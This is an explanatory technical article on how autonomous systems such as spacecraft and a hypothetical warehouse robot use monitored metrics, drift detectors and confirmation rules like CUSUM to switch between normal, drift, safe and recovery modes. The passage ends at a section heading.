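# Safe mode, fallback and recovery in autonomous systems: how monitored metrics trigger changes of operating mode

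## What are operating modes, and why do autonomous systems switch between them?

An autonomous system, such as a spacecraft, a driverless car or a warehouse robot, runs for long stretches without a person steering it. Its designers cannot foresee every fault or change in its surroundings, so they usually give it several operating modes. An operating mode is a named state that determines what the system may do and which controller (the program or circuit that issues commands) is in charge. For example, a delivery drone may fly its whole route under its main software in normal mode, but may have to fly lower and slower in a more cautious mode. A transition is a change from one mode to another. Each transition has a guard condition, which must be true before the system changes mode. The monitor is the component that measures the system and checks these conditions.

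The Open Source Space Foundation's satellite flight software has all of these parts in a very simple form, with only two modes, normal and safe. The software sets a flag in permanent storage just before any planned reboot, and reads and clears it at every start. If the flag is missing and the last recorded mode was normal, the previous session must have ended in a crash, a power cut or a reset by the watchdog (a timer that restarts a computer when it stops responding). The software then enters safe mode and records a system fault as the reason. The guard condition is a test on two stored values, and the monitor evaluates it once per start.

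Few systems can rely on a single flag. Judging how well a robot steers, for example, requires measuring how often it goes wrong, which takes many observations. The monitor therefore computes a metric once per window, which is a fixed stretch of time or number of decisions. It then compares the result with a baseline, the metric's values in normal operation.

A threshold alone does not make a usable guard condition. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor:

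- the assumption or constraint under watch
- the signal, and how often it updates
- the threshold or rule that counts as a loss of validity
- the response, and its deadline
- the authority that confirms or resolves the event

The deadline is probably the easiest of these to overlook, but an alarm is useless if it comes too late for safe intervention. Under the framework, designers should also specify what happens when the monitor itself fails, for instance because its data is stale or a threshold is wrong.

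Setting the threshold involves a trade-off. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of course slides, shows a "maybe unsafe" zone between the safe and always-unsafe states, and a monitor that disables the system as soon as the system enters that zone. A wide zone produces false positives, in which the monitor disables a safe system, while a narrow one produces false negatives, in which an unsafe system keeps running.

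### Spacecraft safe mode

The safe mode of uncrewed spacecraft is the model case of an autonomous system switching operating modes. A probe near Jupiter is too far away for anyone on Earth to catch a fault in time, and there may be no antenna receiving its signal for hours or days. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory design practice backed by work on Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini, states that after a fault during ordinary periods of flight, the spacecraft should put itself into a safe state in which it still accepts commands, and should be able to stay there for about two weeks.

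The same document describes a typical trigger, in which hardware detects that the supply voltage has stayed below a set value for a set time. The power system then sheds every non-essential load and signals the command system, which starts the recovery response. The guard condition includes a duration as well as a limit, so a momentary dip does not trigger the response.

Pujari, Imken and Lightsey give the usual definition of safe mode in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*. Non-essential components are off, and the spacecraft holds an orientation in which it is power positive (it generates more electricity than it uses), thermally stable and commandable from the ground. NASA's software engineering handbook adds that the spacecraft transmits a signal to Earth and needs no immediate commands to stay healthy. These conditions protect against known ways of losing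 a spacecraft through a flat battery, frozen or overheated parts, or loss of contact.

In safe mode, the spacecraft keeps its receiver, heaters and attitude control (the system that keeps it pointing the right way) running. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) describes "safing", the act of entering safe mode, as a change of goals, in which the spacecraft gives up some and keeps those that preserve it. The laboratory's rules, which the handbook reproduces, require the spacecraft to detect and handle further faults while it is in safe mode, because an operator's mistake may have sent it there and a real fault could still follow.

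A badly designed safe mode can damage the system it is meant to protect. An investigation board found that a technically flawed safe mode in the attitude control system directly caused the loss of NASA's Lewis spacecraft. The operators had relied on that unproven mode and had not monitored the spacecraft closely enough in its first days.

Fields other than spaceflight have also adopted safe modes. *CP-12 Safe Mode*, an entry in a US government catalogue of security controls, lists military operations, civilian spaceflight, nuclear power plants and air traffic control as settings in which a system may revert to a predefined safe mode, automatically or manually. Each organisation using the control specifies the conditions that trigger safe mode and the restrictions that apply in it.

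### Why a few modes and not continuous adjustment

Where a system can do harm, engineers tend to prefer a few discrete modes, because they can analyse each mode, test it, and announce it to an operator. A designer could also do without modes. For example, a robot might slow down in proportion to its error rate, which would often lose less working time than a sudden drop to half speed.

The case for analysis is the strongest of the three, and it has a mathematical form. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, uses "mode" for the discrete condition that a vehicle is in, such as having a particular fault. Once that condition is known, the review points out, safety becomes a separate, local problem for each mode. The designer looks for a set of safe states $X_\sigma$ for mode $\sigma$ with this property:

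$$\text{for every } x \in X_\sigma \text{ there is a command } u \text{ such that } f_\sigma(x,u) \in X_\sigma$$

Here $x$ is the current state (for example, position and speed) and $f_\sigma$ is the rule that gives the next state when the vehicle is in mode $\sigma$. From anywhere in the set, some available command leads to another state in the set. A supervisor can therefore keep the vehicle safe indefinitely by overriding the main controller whenever necessary and always choosing such a command. A vehicle with five modes has five such problems to solve, plus the transitions between them. The guarantee holds only if the system has correctly identified which mode applies. If a brake has failed and the monitor has not detected it, the proof for the healthy vehicle no longer holds.

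Discrete modes make testing easier for a similar reason. A team can test one minimal configuration very thoroughly, but not a continuum of half-restricted ones. NASA's software handbook applies this to a flight computer that keeps failing to restart. At each attempt, the software relies on less of its stored state, until it reaches "a fully known and tested initial configuration". Engineers can also trigger a discrete mode on purpose, so they can directly check the 1995 practice's requirement that a fault response must not endanger the spacecraft if it starts when no fault is present.

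Under the 1995 practice, the spacecraft continuously reports to the operator which fault responses are active. An operator who reads "safe mode" on a screen knows at once which functions are off, but would learn much less from "restriction level 0.37".

Operating modes also let a system change how much authority each component has. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates a component's capability from its authority. A controller trained by machine learning may be the best available controller and still lack any proof of safety, so a monitor determines whether it keeps control or a conservative policy takes over, such as a safe hover or emergency braking. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes a similar scheme with escalating restrictions. Breaching a hard threshold narrows the actions open to the system, persistent breaches trigger conservative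 policies, and in a sustained high-risk state the system needs a person's authorisation before it commits to any action.

### A scheme of five modes

A system that takes its limits from its own baseline needs more modes than "normal" and "safe". It also needs a period for gathering the baseline and a controlled way to return to normal operation after a fault. The following five modes cover both needs.

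| Mode | Purpose | What the system may do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning mode | Gather the baseline | Work with restricted authority, for instance slowly or under supervision | The monitor has enough windows for a baseline (to stable mode) |
| Stable mode | Do the normal job | Everything within its remit, under the main controller | A metric moves away from the baseline (to drift mode) |
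| Drift mode | Carry on with caution while the cause is unclear | Continue under tighter limits, for instance at lower speed | The metric returns to the baseline (to stable mode) or gets worse (to safe mode) |
| Safe mode | Preserve the system and its surroundings | Minimal functions only, usually under a simpler controller | The cause is out of the way, and a person or a preset rule releases the system (to recovery mode) |
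| Recovery mode | Restore functions in stages and test them | Only the functions that the current stage allows | Every test succeeds (to stable mode) or one fails (back to safe mode) |

A broken hard limit, such as a minimum distance from people, leads straight to safe mode from any of the other four.

These five names are not standard, and no standard set seems to exist. *Beyond Fail-Safe* (Bhanot, 2026), an article on a website for software developers, uses nominal, degraded and "minimal risk maneuver". The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has normal, degradation and emergency stop modes. Meta (2026) describes a software controller that escalates from maintaining to conserving to pausing. It halts in another state, diagnosing, and hands over to a person once a systemic fault repeats.

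The three schemes match the table fairly well, though not exactly. Nominal, normal and maintaining correspond to stable mode, degraded, degradation and conserving correspond to drift mode, and the last step of each escalation corresponds to safe mode. However, "degraded" often implies that the system has lost some capability, whereas drift mode requires only that a metric has moved, which can happen when nothing is broken. An emergency stop or a manoeuvre onto the hard shoulder is an action that leads to a safe state, while safe mode also covers what happens afterwards. None of the three schemes has a separate mode for learning or recovery.

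In the racing scheme, three checks run side by side, each selects a mode, and the car adopts the most conservative one. If one check selects an emergency stop and the other two select normal running, the car makes an emergency stop. The same rule carries over directly to any system with more than one metric.

A system's operating mode, which describes how cautiously it is currently operating, is distinct from its actual condition. NASA's draft handbook calls an intended, acceptable state nominal and divides off-nominal states into anomalous, degraded and failed. A robot with a worn wheel can be in a degraded condition but still in stable mode because the monitor has not yet detected the wear. The detection delay is the time between the real change in condition and the mode transition it should trigger.

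### Fail-safe and fail-operational

What a system should do in safe mode depends on whether it can stop safely. A fail-safe system stops when a failure occurs, while a fail-operational system must keep working because stopping would be dangerous.

The definitions of "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" are not settled. NASA (2018), in its glossary of safety terms, defines a fail-safe design as one that reacts to a failure by switching to, or staying in, a safe operating mode that "may include system shut down", so a fail-safe system does not have to shut down. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, surveyed the definitions in use and found no established normative ones. The meaning of "fail-operational" varies more. Some authors use it to mean full performance after any single failure, while others, such as the real-time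 systems researcher Hermann Kopetz, require only a minimal level of service. The term alone therefore doesn't show how much of a vehicle's function remains after a failure. Some authors use "fail-degraded" for a system that continues at reduced performance.

Kopetz also notes that a safe state is a condition of the object under control, not of the computer. A crashed computer in a parked car is harmless. Bhanot gives the example of a car at 65 mph whose perception software misses a deadline, where a restart would leave nobody driving. He also describes a humanoid robot carrying a heavy load, which would fall over if it cut the power to its joints. A surgical robot, by contrast, can freeze its arm in place.

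The same machine can be fail-safe at some times and not at others. A spacecraft is fail-safe for most of its flight. When a fault occurs, it stops its observations, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits. During a critical event such as orbit insertion, when the engine must fire on time or the mission is over, the 1995 practice puts completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety.

### The warehouse robot

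The calculations use one invented example with invented numbers. A robot carries goods around a warehouse and steers with a learned controller. A simpler, better-verified fallback controller takes over when the learned one is no longer trustworthy.

With each decision, the learned controller also predicts where the robot will be a moment later. The monitor compares this prediction with the robot's actual position and counts the decision as an error if the prediction misses by more than a set limit. It scores 100 decisions in each one-minute window and calculates an error rate for that window. In normal work, the baseline error rate is 5%, or about five errors per window on average. The count varies by chance. If errors are independent, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}$, or about 2.2, so a window with three or seven errors is not unusual.

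The robot can make an error in this sense, by slightly mispredicting its position, and still deliver the box. A rise in the error rate suggests that something has changed, perhaps because a wheel is worn, the floor is wet or the load is heavier than those the controller handled in training. A robot that predicts its own position perfectly while driving towards a person makes no errors by this metric, so its monitor must measure other things too.

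## Which measurements should trigger a change of mode?

No single measurement covers every way a system can go wrong, so designers combine four kinds of trigger: hard physical limits, missing signals, statistical changes in errors or inputs, and the controller's uncertainty. In practice, these triggers differ mainly in how much information about normal behaviour the monitor needs in advance.

### Hard limits and missing signals

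A hard limit is a fixed bound on a physical quantity, such as a spacecraft's supply voltage or a robot's distance from people. It comes from physics or a safety rule rather than past behaviour, so the monitor needs no baseline and can enforce it from the first minute of operation.

Hard limits miss problems that develop while readings are still within bounds. A worn wheel may degrade the robot's steering for days before the robot comes too close to anything. Hard limits also depend on working sensors, and a distance sensor stuck at a safe value will never trigger the limit. When a reading crosses the limit, there may be little time to act, so some designs set the limit at a point where the fallback controller can still recover.

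A monitor can also react to the absence of a signal. A watchdog timer counts down, and a healthy program resets the countdown at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer restarts the computer. Because the timer only checks for these resets, it works without any information about what went wrong, but it can't detect a program that keeps resetting the countdown while issuing bad commands.

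Spacecraft apply the same principle to their radio link with a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the receiver as unreliable. It then tries to restore contact, in some cases by switching to spare radio hardware, or puts the spacecraft into safe mode. Without this timer, a receiver fault could end the mission, because no repair command would get through. The timer also runs out if the receiver works but operators send nothing, so they must send a command before the time is up.

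### Error rates and input statistics

Statistical triggers can detect changes even when no measurement crosses its limit. Machine-learning researchers call such changes concept drift. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, distinguish real drift, a change in how the right answer depends on the inputs, from virtual drift, a change in the inputs alone. A worn wheel causes real drift, because the same steering command now takes the robot somewhere else. Boxes in a new colour cause only virtual drift if the robot still steers past them as reliably as before.

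An error rate measures the harm directly, but calculating it requires the correct answer for each decision. The warehouse robot gets this answer within moments by measuring where it ended up. A program that predicts whether a machine part will fail within a year has to wait up to a year, and gets no answer if an engineer replaces the part early. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) call this wait the verification delay in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, and consider error monitoring impractical when the delay is long.

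A system can answer promptly and still be wrong. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated runs in which a robot's own check reported success even though the robot had not completed the task. A monitor that relied on this check would count those failures as correct decisions.

Input statistics are available immediately, but they don't show whether the controller still works. Cerqueira and colleagues tested a detector that monitors only the inputs. It detected 96% of the changes when they abruptly scrambled the order of the input features, but none when they changed the correct answers and left the inputs alone.

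Input detectors can also raise an alarm over a shift that does little harm. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a controller completed 79% of its simulated tasks in familiar scenes and still completed 64% after the researchers rearranged the objects. The rate fell to 34% when they disturbed the camera view and to 6% when they changed the wording of the instructions. A test for novelty alone would not show which of these input shifts matters most. An input alarm is therefore a better reason to enter drift mode than safe mode.

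### The Drift Detection Method and ADWIN

A well-known way to turn an error rate into an alarm is the Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed for programs that learn from a stream of examples. While conditions are stable, the error rate of such a program should fall or level off, so a rise too large for chance suggests that something has changed. The method works as follows:

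1. After each decision, it calculates $p$, the share of errors among the $n$ decisions so far, and the standard deviation $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.
2. Whenever $p + s$ reaches a new low, it stores the current values as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
3. It issues a warning when $p + s \geq p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, and starts collecting examples for a new model.
4. It declares drift when $p + s \geq p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$, and trains the new model on the examples since the warning.
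5. If the error rate falls again after a warning without reaching the drift level, it treats the warning as a false alarm.

Gama and colleagues associate the two levels with 95% and 99% confidence, using an approximation that holds above about 30 decisions. Those percentages apply to a single check, but the method checks after every decision, so at least one false alarm is more likely over a long run.

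Suppose the warehouse robot has made 2,000 decisions with an error rate of 5%, its lowest so far. Then $s_{\min}$ is about 0.49 percentage points, and $p + s$ must reach 5.97% for a warning and 6.46% for drift. A wheel fault then doubles the true error rate to 10%. If errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 220 more decisions and the drift alarm after about 490, or roughly five minutes. The delay occurs because $p$ is an average over the whole history, so a longer healthy record makes the method slower to react. After 20,000 normal decisions, the same fault would take about 1,300 decisions, or 13 minutes, to trigger the drift alarm.

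Gama and colleagues mostly evaluated the retrained models rather than the alarms. On one artificial dataset, a neural network's final error rate was 35.1% without the method and 0.2% with it. A perceptron, a much simpler model, improved little on most datasets and did slightly worse on some. The method also raised no alarm on a census dataset that should have been stable, though one dataset is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

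Retraining makes sense for a price forecast, but less so for a robot with a worn wheel. A controller retrained on recent data would learn to drive with the worn wheel, and the higher error rate could become the new standard. A designer can keep the two alarm levels but change the responses, for example by having the warning start drift mode and the drift alarm start safe mode. Retraining can then wait until someone has found the cause.

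*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing". ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and compares the average of an older part with that of a newer part, trying different split points. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older data. While nothing changes, the window grows and its estimate of the average becomes more precise. The user does not have to guess how fast conditions will change, and Bifet and Gavaldà give mathematical bounds on the rates of false positives and false negatives.

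A difference between two averages can also mean that performance has improved. Iovine and colleagues argue that only a deterioration should raise an alarm, so a monitor built on ADWIN should check the direction of the change before it restricts the robot.

### How well drift detectors perform

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any drift already in it, then introduced one of four kinds of change at a random point, either abruptly or gradually. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and kind of change. An alarm counted as correct if it came during a gradual change or within a set number of observations after either type of change was complete. That number ranged from 500 to 2,500, depending on the dataset.

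The table shows the range of each measure across the four kinds of change for four of the detectors. Recall is the share of changes detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. GMA uses a moving average that gives recent errors more weight. SEED had the best overall balance of recall and precision.

| Detector | Recall, abrupt change | Recall, gradual change | Precision, gradual change |
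|---|---|---|---|
| Drift Detection Method | 4–29% | 69–89% | 4–8% |
| ADWIN | 40–55% | 10–34% | 3–10% |
| GMA | 97–100% | 100% | 7–8% |
| SEED | 29–93% | 19–87% | 9–33% |

GMA detected practically every change because it raised alarms almost constantly, and more than nine in ten of them were false. Frequent alarms probably also explain the Drift Detection Method's high recall on gradual changes, since its precision there is just as low and the period in which an alarm counts as a detection is twice as long as for abrupt changes. Even with SEED, at least two thirds of the alarms on gradual changes were false. A robot that went into safe mode at every such alarm would usually stop when nothing had changed.

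Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and rated the Drift Detection Method differently from Cerqueira and colleagues. They found that ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while the Drift Detection Method was slow and raised few false alarms. They used the default settings, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on the other datasets, which may explain part of the disagreement.

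A detector's performance also depends on the model whose errors it monitors. On one artificial data stream, Iovine and colleagues ran the Drift Detection Method with three different models. With one, false alarms were on average about 238,000 observations apart, and with another only about 1,400. Cerqueira and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same across five models on an electricity dataset, but their scores varied a lot. A published false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will behave on a new controller, and a designer has to measure the rate on that controller.

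### The controller's own uncertainty

A controller may be uncertain before it makes any measurable error, so its uncertainty can serve as an early trigger. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) studies robot controllers that learn from demonstrations and generate actions partly at random. Its monitor, FIPER, samples a batch of possible actions from the controller in the same situation and measures how scattered they are.

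FIPER measures the entropy of a robot's proposed actions, which is low when the actions form a few tight clusters and high when they are scattered. A simple measure of spread would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right proposes widely different actions even though both options are good. FIPER also calculates a novelty score for the camera images and other inputs, and raises an alarm only if both scores, summed over a short period, exceed their thresholds.

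Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, setting the thresholds from 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. It detected 91% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 35% of successful ones. When either score alone could trigger an alarm, it detected every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. A stricter threshold, with both scores required, cut false alarms to 16% and detection to 72%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold type and the length of the summing period based on results from the same five tasks.

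False alarms in a third of successful runs might be tolerable if each one only slows the robot down, but would be far too many if each one stops it. A trigger based on uncertainty also misses confident mistakes, because a controller that has learned the wrong action proposes it every time with low entropy. It can also miss a worn wheel, which may not affect the proposed actions.

Detection rates for such monitors should be read together with the time of the alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a warning at any point in a failed run as a detection, even if it comes too late for anyone to intervene. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports alarm time separately from accuracy, which it defines as the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. With the robot controller OpenVLA, FIPER reached 81% accuracy,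 but its alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run (counting a missed failure as 100%). ReAP, which also predicts the outcome of the robot's next actions, was less accurate, at 77%, but raised its alarm after 33% of the run.

The same comparison shows how much a monitor's accuracy depends on its controller. A monitor that reads the controller's internal signals was 69% accurate with OpenVLA and 87% accurate with another controller, $\pi_0$, on the same tasks. Results from tests on one robot are similarly limited. A typical benchmark covers one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure, so *FailBench* (2026) combines 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources.

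A threshold can become unreliable outside the conditions in which engineers set it. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. With $\pi_0$ in control, an existing detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.41. Adding deliberately disturbed runs to its training and calibration data raised this to 0.54. Labelling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. That baseline is high because more than half of the runs failed and F1 gives no credit for leaving successful runs alone, but the detector's scores were still low.

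### How learning mode sets the baseline

All statistical triggers need a record of normal behaviour, which the system gathers in learning mode. The warehouse robot spends 20 windows there, or 2,000 decisions. If it makes 100 errors, the monitor estimates the baseline error rate at 5%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{2000}} \approx 0.0049$$

or about 0.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 4% and 6%. A single window would give a standard error of 2.2 points, too imprecise to tell a good robot from a mediocre one.

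The monitor then needs an alarm limit. If the true error rate is 5% and errors are independent, a limit of 11 errors per window causes a false alarm in about 1.2% of windows, or about one every 87 minutes. Lowering the limit to 10 raises this to 2.8%, or about one every 35 minutes, but detects faults sooner. If the error rate doubles to 10%, a limit of 10 triggers an alarm in 55% of windows, compared with 42% for a limit of 11.

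A small mistake in the baseline has a similar effect. If the robot's true normal rate is 6% but the estimate from learning mode is 5%, the limit of 11 causes false alarms in 3.8% of windows, about three times as many as planned.

More windows reduce this kind of mistake, but only if they represent normal work. Twenty consecutive minutes in one dry aisle with light boxes are a poor guide to the error rate in a wet loading bay. The robot also works with restricted authority in learning mode. If it drives slowly while gathering its baseline, the error rate may rise as soon as it enters stable mode and speeds up, even though nothing is wrong. The designer can include supervised runs at full speed in the baseline, or start stable mode with a provisional limit.

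A fault already present during learning is a worse problem. Suppose the robot starts with a worn wheel and an error rate of 10%. The monitor records 10% as normal and sets the limit at 18 errors per window to keep false alarms near 1%. If the wheel then deteriorates and the error rate reaches 15%, only 24% of windows trigger an alarm, compared with 90% under the limit of 11 learned from a healthy robot.

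Some ways of setting a threshold are especially sensitive to bad runs wrongly labelled as successful. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If a new successful run resembles those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20, or 5%. But a single mislabelled run among the 19 could raise the threshold for every later run.

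Statistical triggers cannot reveal a contaminated baseline, because they measure only change from that baseline. The monitor needs an outside reference, such as factory test results or the error rates of other robots of the same type. If the baseline exceeds a preset ceiling, the robot should stay in learning mode until someone has inspected the robot.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline doesn't change after learning mode ends, while a rolling baseline is continually recalculated from recent windows. The choice between them matters most for slow changes.

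Suppose the robot's wheel wears gradually and the error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points per window, from 5% to 10% over 100 minutes. A rolling baseline that averages the previous 20 windows trails the true rate by only about half a point, so it ends at about 9.5%, and ten errors in a window look normal. If the monitor keeps its alarm limit six errors above the baseline, the limit rises from 11 to between 15 and 16. A limit fixed at 11 would trigger an alarm in 42% of windows at the final error rate.

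A rolling baseline works better than a fixed one when conditions change for good reasons. If the warehouse gets a new floor on which every robot makes slightly more errors, a fixed baseline produces alarms until someone resets it. Operators who get used to such alarms may start to ignore them.

In *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G*, Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor for programs that control mobile networks. It compares each program's live inputs and outputs with a rolling reference and raises an alarm if a significant difference persists. The system first recalibrates the statistics that put the program's data on a common scale. If this and later repairs fail and no replacement program is available, a rule-based safety policy takes over. Ghassemi and colleagues leave the choice of statistical test, threshold and window length to a later study. Recalibrating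 first would be risky for a robot because it could hide the effects of gradual wear.

A monitor can keep both a rolling baseline, to detect sudden changes from recent conditions, and a fixed baseline, to limit how far the rolling one may move in total. If the warehouse lays a new floor, an engineer can send the robot back to learning mode to gather a new fixed baseline.

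## How many windows should confirm a change before the system acts?

With a limit of 11 errors per window, the warehouse robot raises a false alarm about once every 87 minutes. If every alarm sent it into safe mode, it would stop needlessly five or six times in an eight-hour shift. The usual remedy is confirmation, which requires a signal to persist over several readings or windows before it triggers a transition. Each extra window makes false alarms rarer but adds to the detection delay.

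A designer decides how often false alarms are tolerable, then looks for the rule with the shortest delay that stays within that limit. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed. Without a limit on this rate, the quickest rule would be to raise the alarm on the first frame of every video.

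### Several alarms in a row

The simplest rule acts after $k$ alarms in a row. Suppose each window raises an alarm with probability $q$, independently of the others, and let $E_k$ be the average number of windows until the $k$-th alarm in a row. The monitor must first see $k-1$ in a row, which takes $E_{k-1}$ windows on average, and then needs one more window. With probability $q$ that window completes the run. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. This gives

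$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + (1-q)E_k$$

and, since $E_0 = 0$,

$$E_k = \frac{1-q^k}{(1-q)\,q^k}$$

The formula for $E_k$ gives the average time to a false alarm when $q$ is the value for a healthy robot, and the average detection delay when $q$ is the value for a faulty one. At the normal error rate of 5%, a window reaches the limit of 11 errors with probability 0.0115. The probability rises to 0.18 at an error rate of 8%, 0.42 at 10% and 0.90 at 15%.

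| Alarms in a row | Windows to a false alarm | Delay at 8% errors | Delay at 10% errors | Delay at 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7,700 | 38 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 670,000 | 223 | 22 | 3.7 |

The robot's windows last one minute, so 7,700 windows are a little over five days of continuous work and 670,000 are about 15 months. The delays count from the first full window after the change, so a fault that begins just after a window starts can add most of a minute to the delay.

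Requiring a second window to confirm a change makes false alarms almost 90 times rarer and adds just over a minute of delay when the fault is severe. The delay is much longer for a mild fault, because most windows stay under the limit and each of them resets the count. At an error rate of 8%, the robot would work for more than half an hour before two alarms came in a row, and for nearly four hours before three did.

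These intervals are for one robot and one metric. In a warehouse with 50 such robots, requiring two windows in a row would produce a false transition about every two and a half hours, and requiring three would produce one about every nine days. Adding a second, independent metric with the same rule would roughly double the number of false transitions. A false-alarm rate that seems very low when testing one robot can therefore be a nuisance across a fleet.

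### When alarms come in clusters

The formula assumes that windows are independent of one another, which is often untrue. A robot may spend several minutes crossing a wet patch, and a heavy batch of boxes may last an hour. Neither is a fault, but both produce clusters of alarms.

Suppose the healthy robot still raises an alarm in 1.15% of windows, but half of all alarms are followed by another in the next window. For the overall share to stay the same, the probability of an alarm after a quiet window must fall to about 0.58%. A first alarm then takes about 172 windows on average. Because only half of these are followed immediately by a second, two in a row occur about every 347 windows, or every six hours, instead of every five days.

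Requiring more windows helps little. A rule of three in a row extends the interval between false alarms only to about 695 windows, because each extra window now halves the number of false alarms instead of dividing it by 87. If the disturbance usually lasts several windows, the rule has to require more consecutive windows than that.

A designer can also create this dependence by accident. If the monitor computes the error rate over the last 100 decisions and updates it every ten, neighbouring windows share 90 decisions. A second alarm then rests mostly on the same evidence as the first, so the windows used to confirm a change should not overlap.

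Learning mode is too short to measure how strongly alarms cluster. Its 20 windows contain 0.23 alarms on average, so the robot will usually finish it without an alarm. Collecting even 30 alarms from a healthy robot would take about 44 hours. Until those data exist, 7,700 windows is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

### k-of-n rules and CUSUM

Requiring consecutive alarms is strict, since one quiet window restarts the count. Under a less strict $k$-of-$n$ rule, the system acts when at least $k$ of the last $n$ windows raised an alarm. With a two-of-three rule, two alarms separated by a quiet window are enough. This suits faults that come and go, such as a loose connector. For the robot, the two-of-three rule cuts the delay at 8% errors from 38 windows to 23, but halves the time between false alarms to about 3,900 windows.

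Both rules record only whether a window reached the limit, so a window with ten errors counts the same as one with three. If a fault pushed the count to nine or ten in every window, neither rule would ever act, even though such a sequence is practically impossible for a healthy robot.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps this information by adding up small excesses. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) credits the method to Page and describes it as one of the most widely used for detecting a change quickly. After each window with $x$ errors, the monitor updates a running total:

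$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + x - r)$$

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test subtracts a reference $r$ from each window's error count and adds the result to a running total $S$, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. The test raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a limit $h$. The reference $r$ lies between the normal count and the count that the designer wants to detect. For a change from five errors per window to eight, a natural choice is 6.5.

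While the robot is healthy, its average count is 1.5 below the reference, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At an error rate of 8%, the average count is 1.5 above the reference and the total climbs. For example, if eight windows have 8, 9, 5, 10, 8, 7, 10 and 9 errors, the total after each window is 1.5, 4, 2.5, 6, 7.5, 8, 11.5 and 14. With a limit of 12, the eighth window triggers the alarm. The other two rules would not have triggered one, because no window had 11 errors.

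The zero in the formula stops the total from falling far below zero during a long healthy period. Without it, the total would have to climb back to zero after a later fault, which would delay detection. A long healthy record slows the Drift Detection Method in a similar way.

| Rule | Windows to a false alarm | Delay at 8% errors | Delay at 10% errors | Delay at 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
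| Two in a row | 7,700 | 38 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Two of the last three | 3,900 | 23 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, reference 6.5, limit 12 | roughly 4,000 | about 9 | about 4 | about 2 |

The CUSUM figures are approximations. Treating the error counts as normally distributed gives about 10,000 windows between false alarms. Real error counts have a longer upper tail, and allowing for this lowers the figure to roughly 4,000. Raising the limit to 13 would increase it to around 7,000 and add less than one window to the delay at 8% errors. CUSUM would then still detect the mild fault about four times as fast as requiring two alarms in a row, with a similar rate of false alarms.

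This advantage has a mathematical basis. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule with a given false-alarm rate has the shortest expected delay for every possible moment of change. Lorden therefore compared rules by their worst-case expected delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that he showed CUSUM approaches the best possible result on this measure as false alarms become rarer. The basic result assumes independent observations. For dependent observations, later researchers found a lower bound on the delay and an algorithm that approaches it, but a designer still has to know how the windows depend on one another.

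*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) finds that CUSUM's average detection delay is long for faint changes and short for others. If the robot's error rate rose only to 6%, the average count would still be below the reference, so the total would keep falling back.

CUSUM is also less tolerant of a bad baseline, which is probably the best argument against using it in a system that sets its own limits. Suppose the robot's true normal error rate is 6% but learning mode estimated it at 5%. The two-in-a-row rule would then cause a false alarm about every 730 windows, while CUSUM with a limit of 12 would cause one every 100 windows or slightly more. CUSUM does worse because it adds up small excesses over the baseline, including those caused by an error in the baseline itself. If the baseline comes from only 20 windows, it may be wiser to start with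 a run rule and switch to CUSUM once there are more data.

### The time budget

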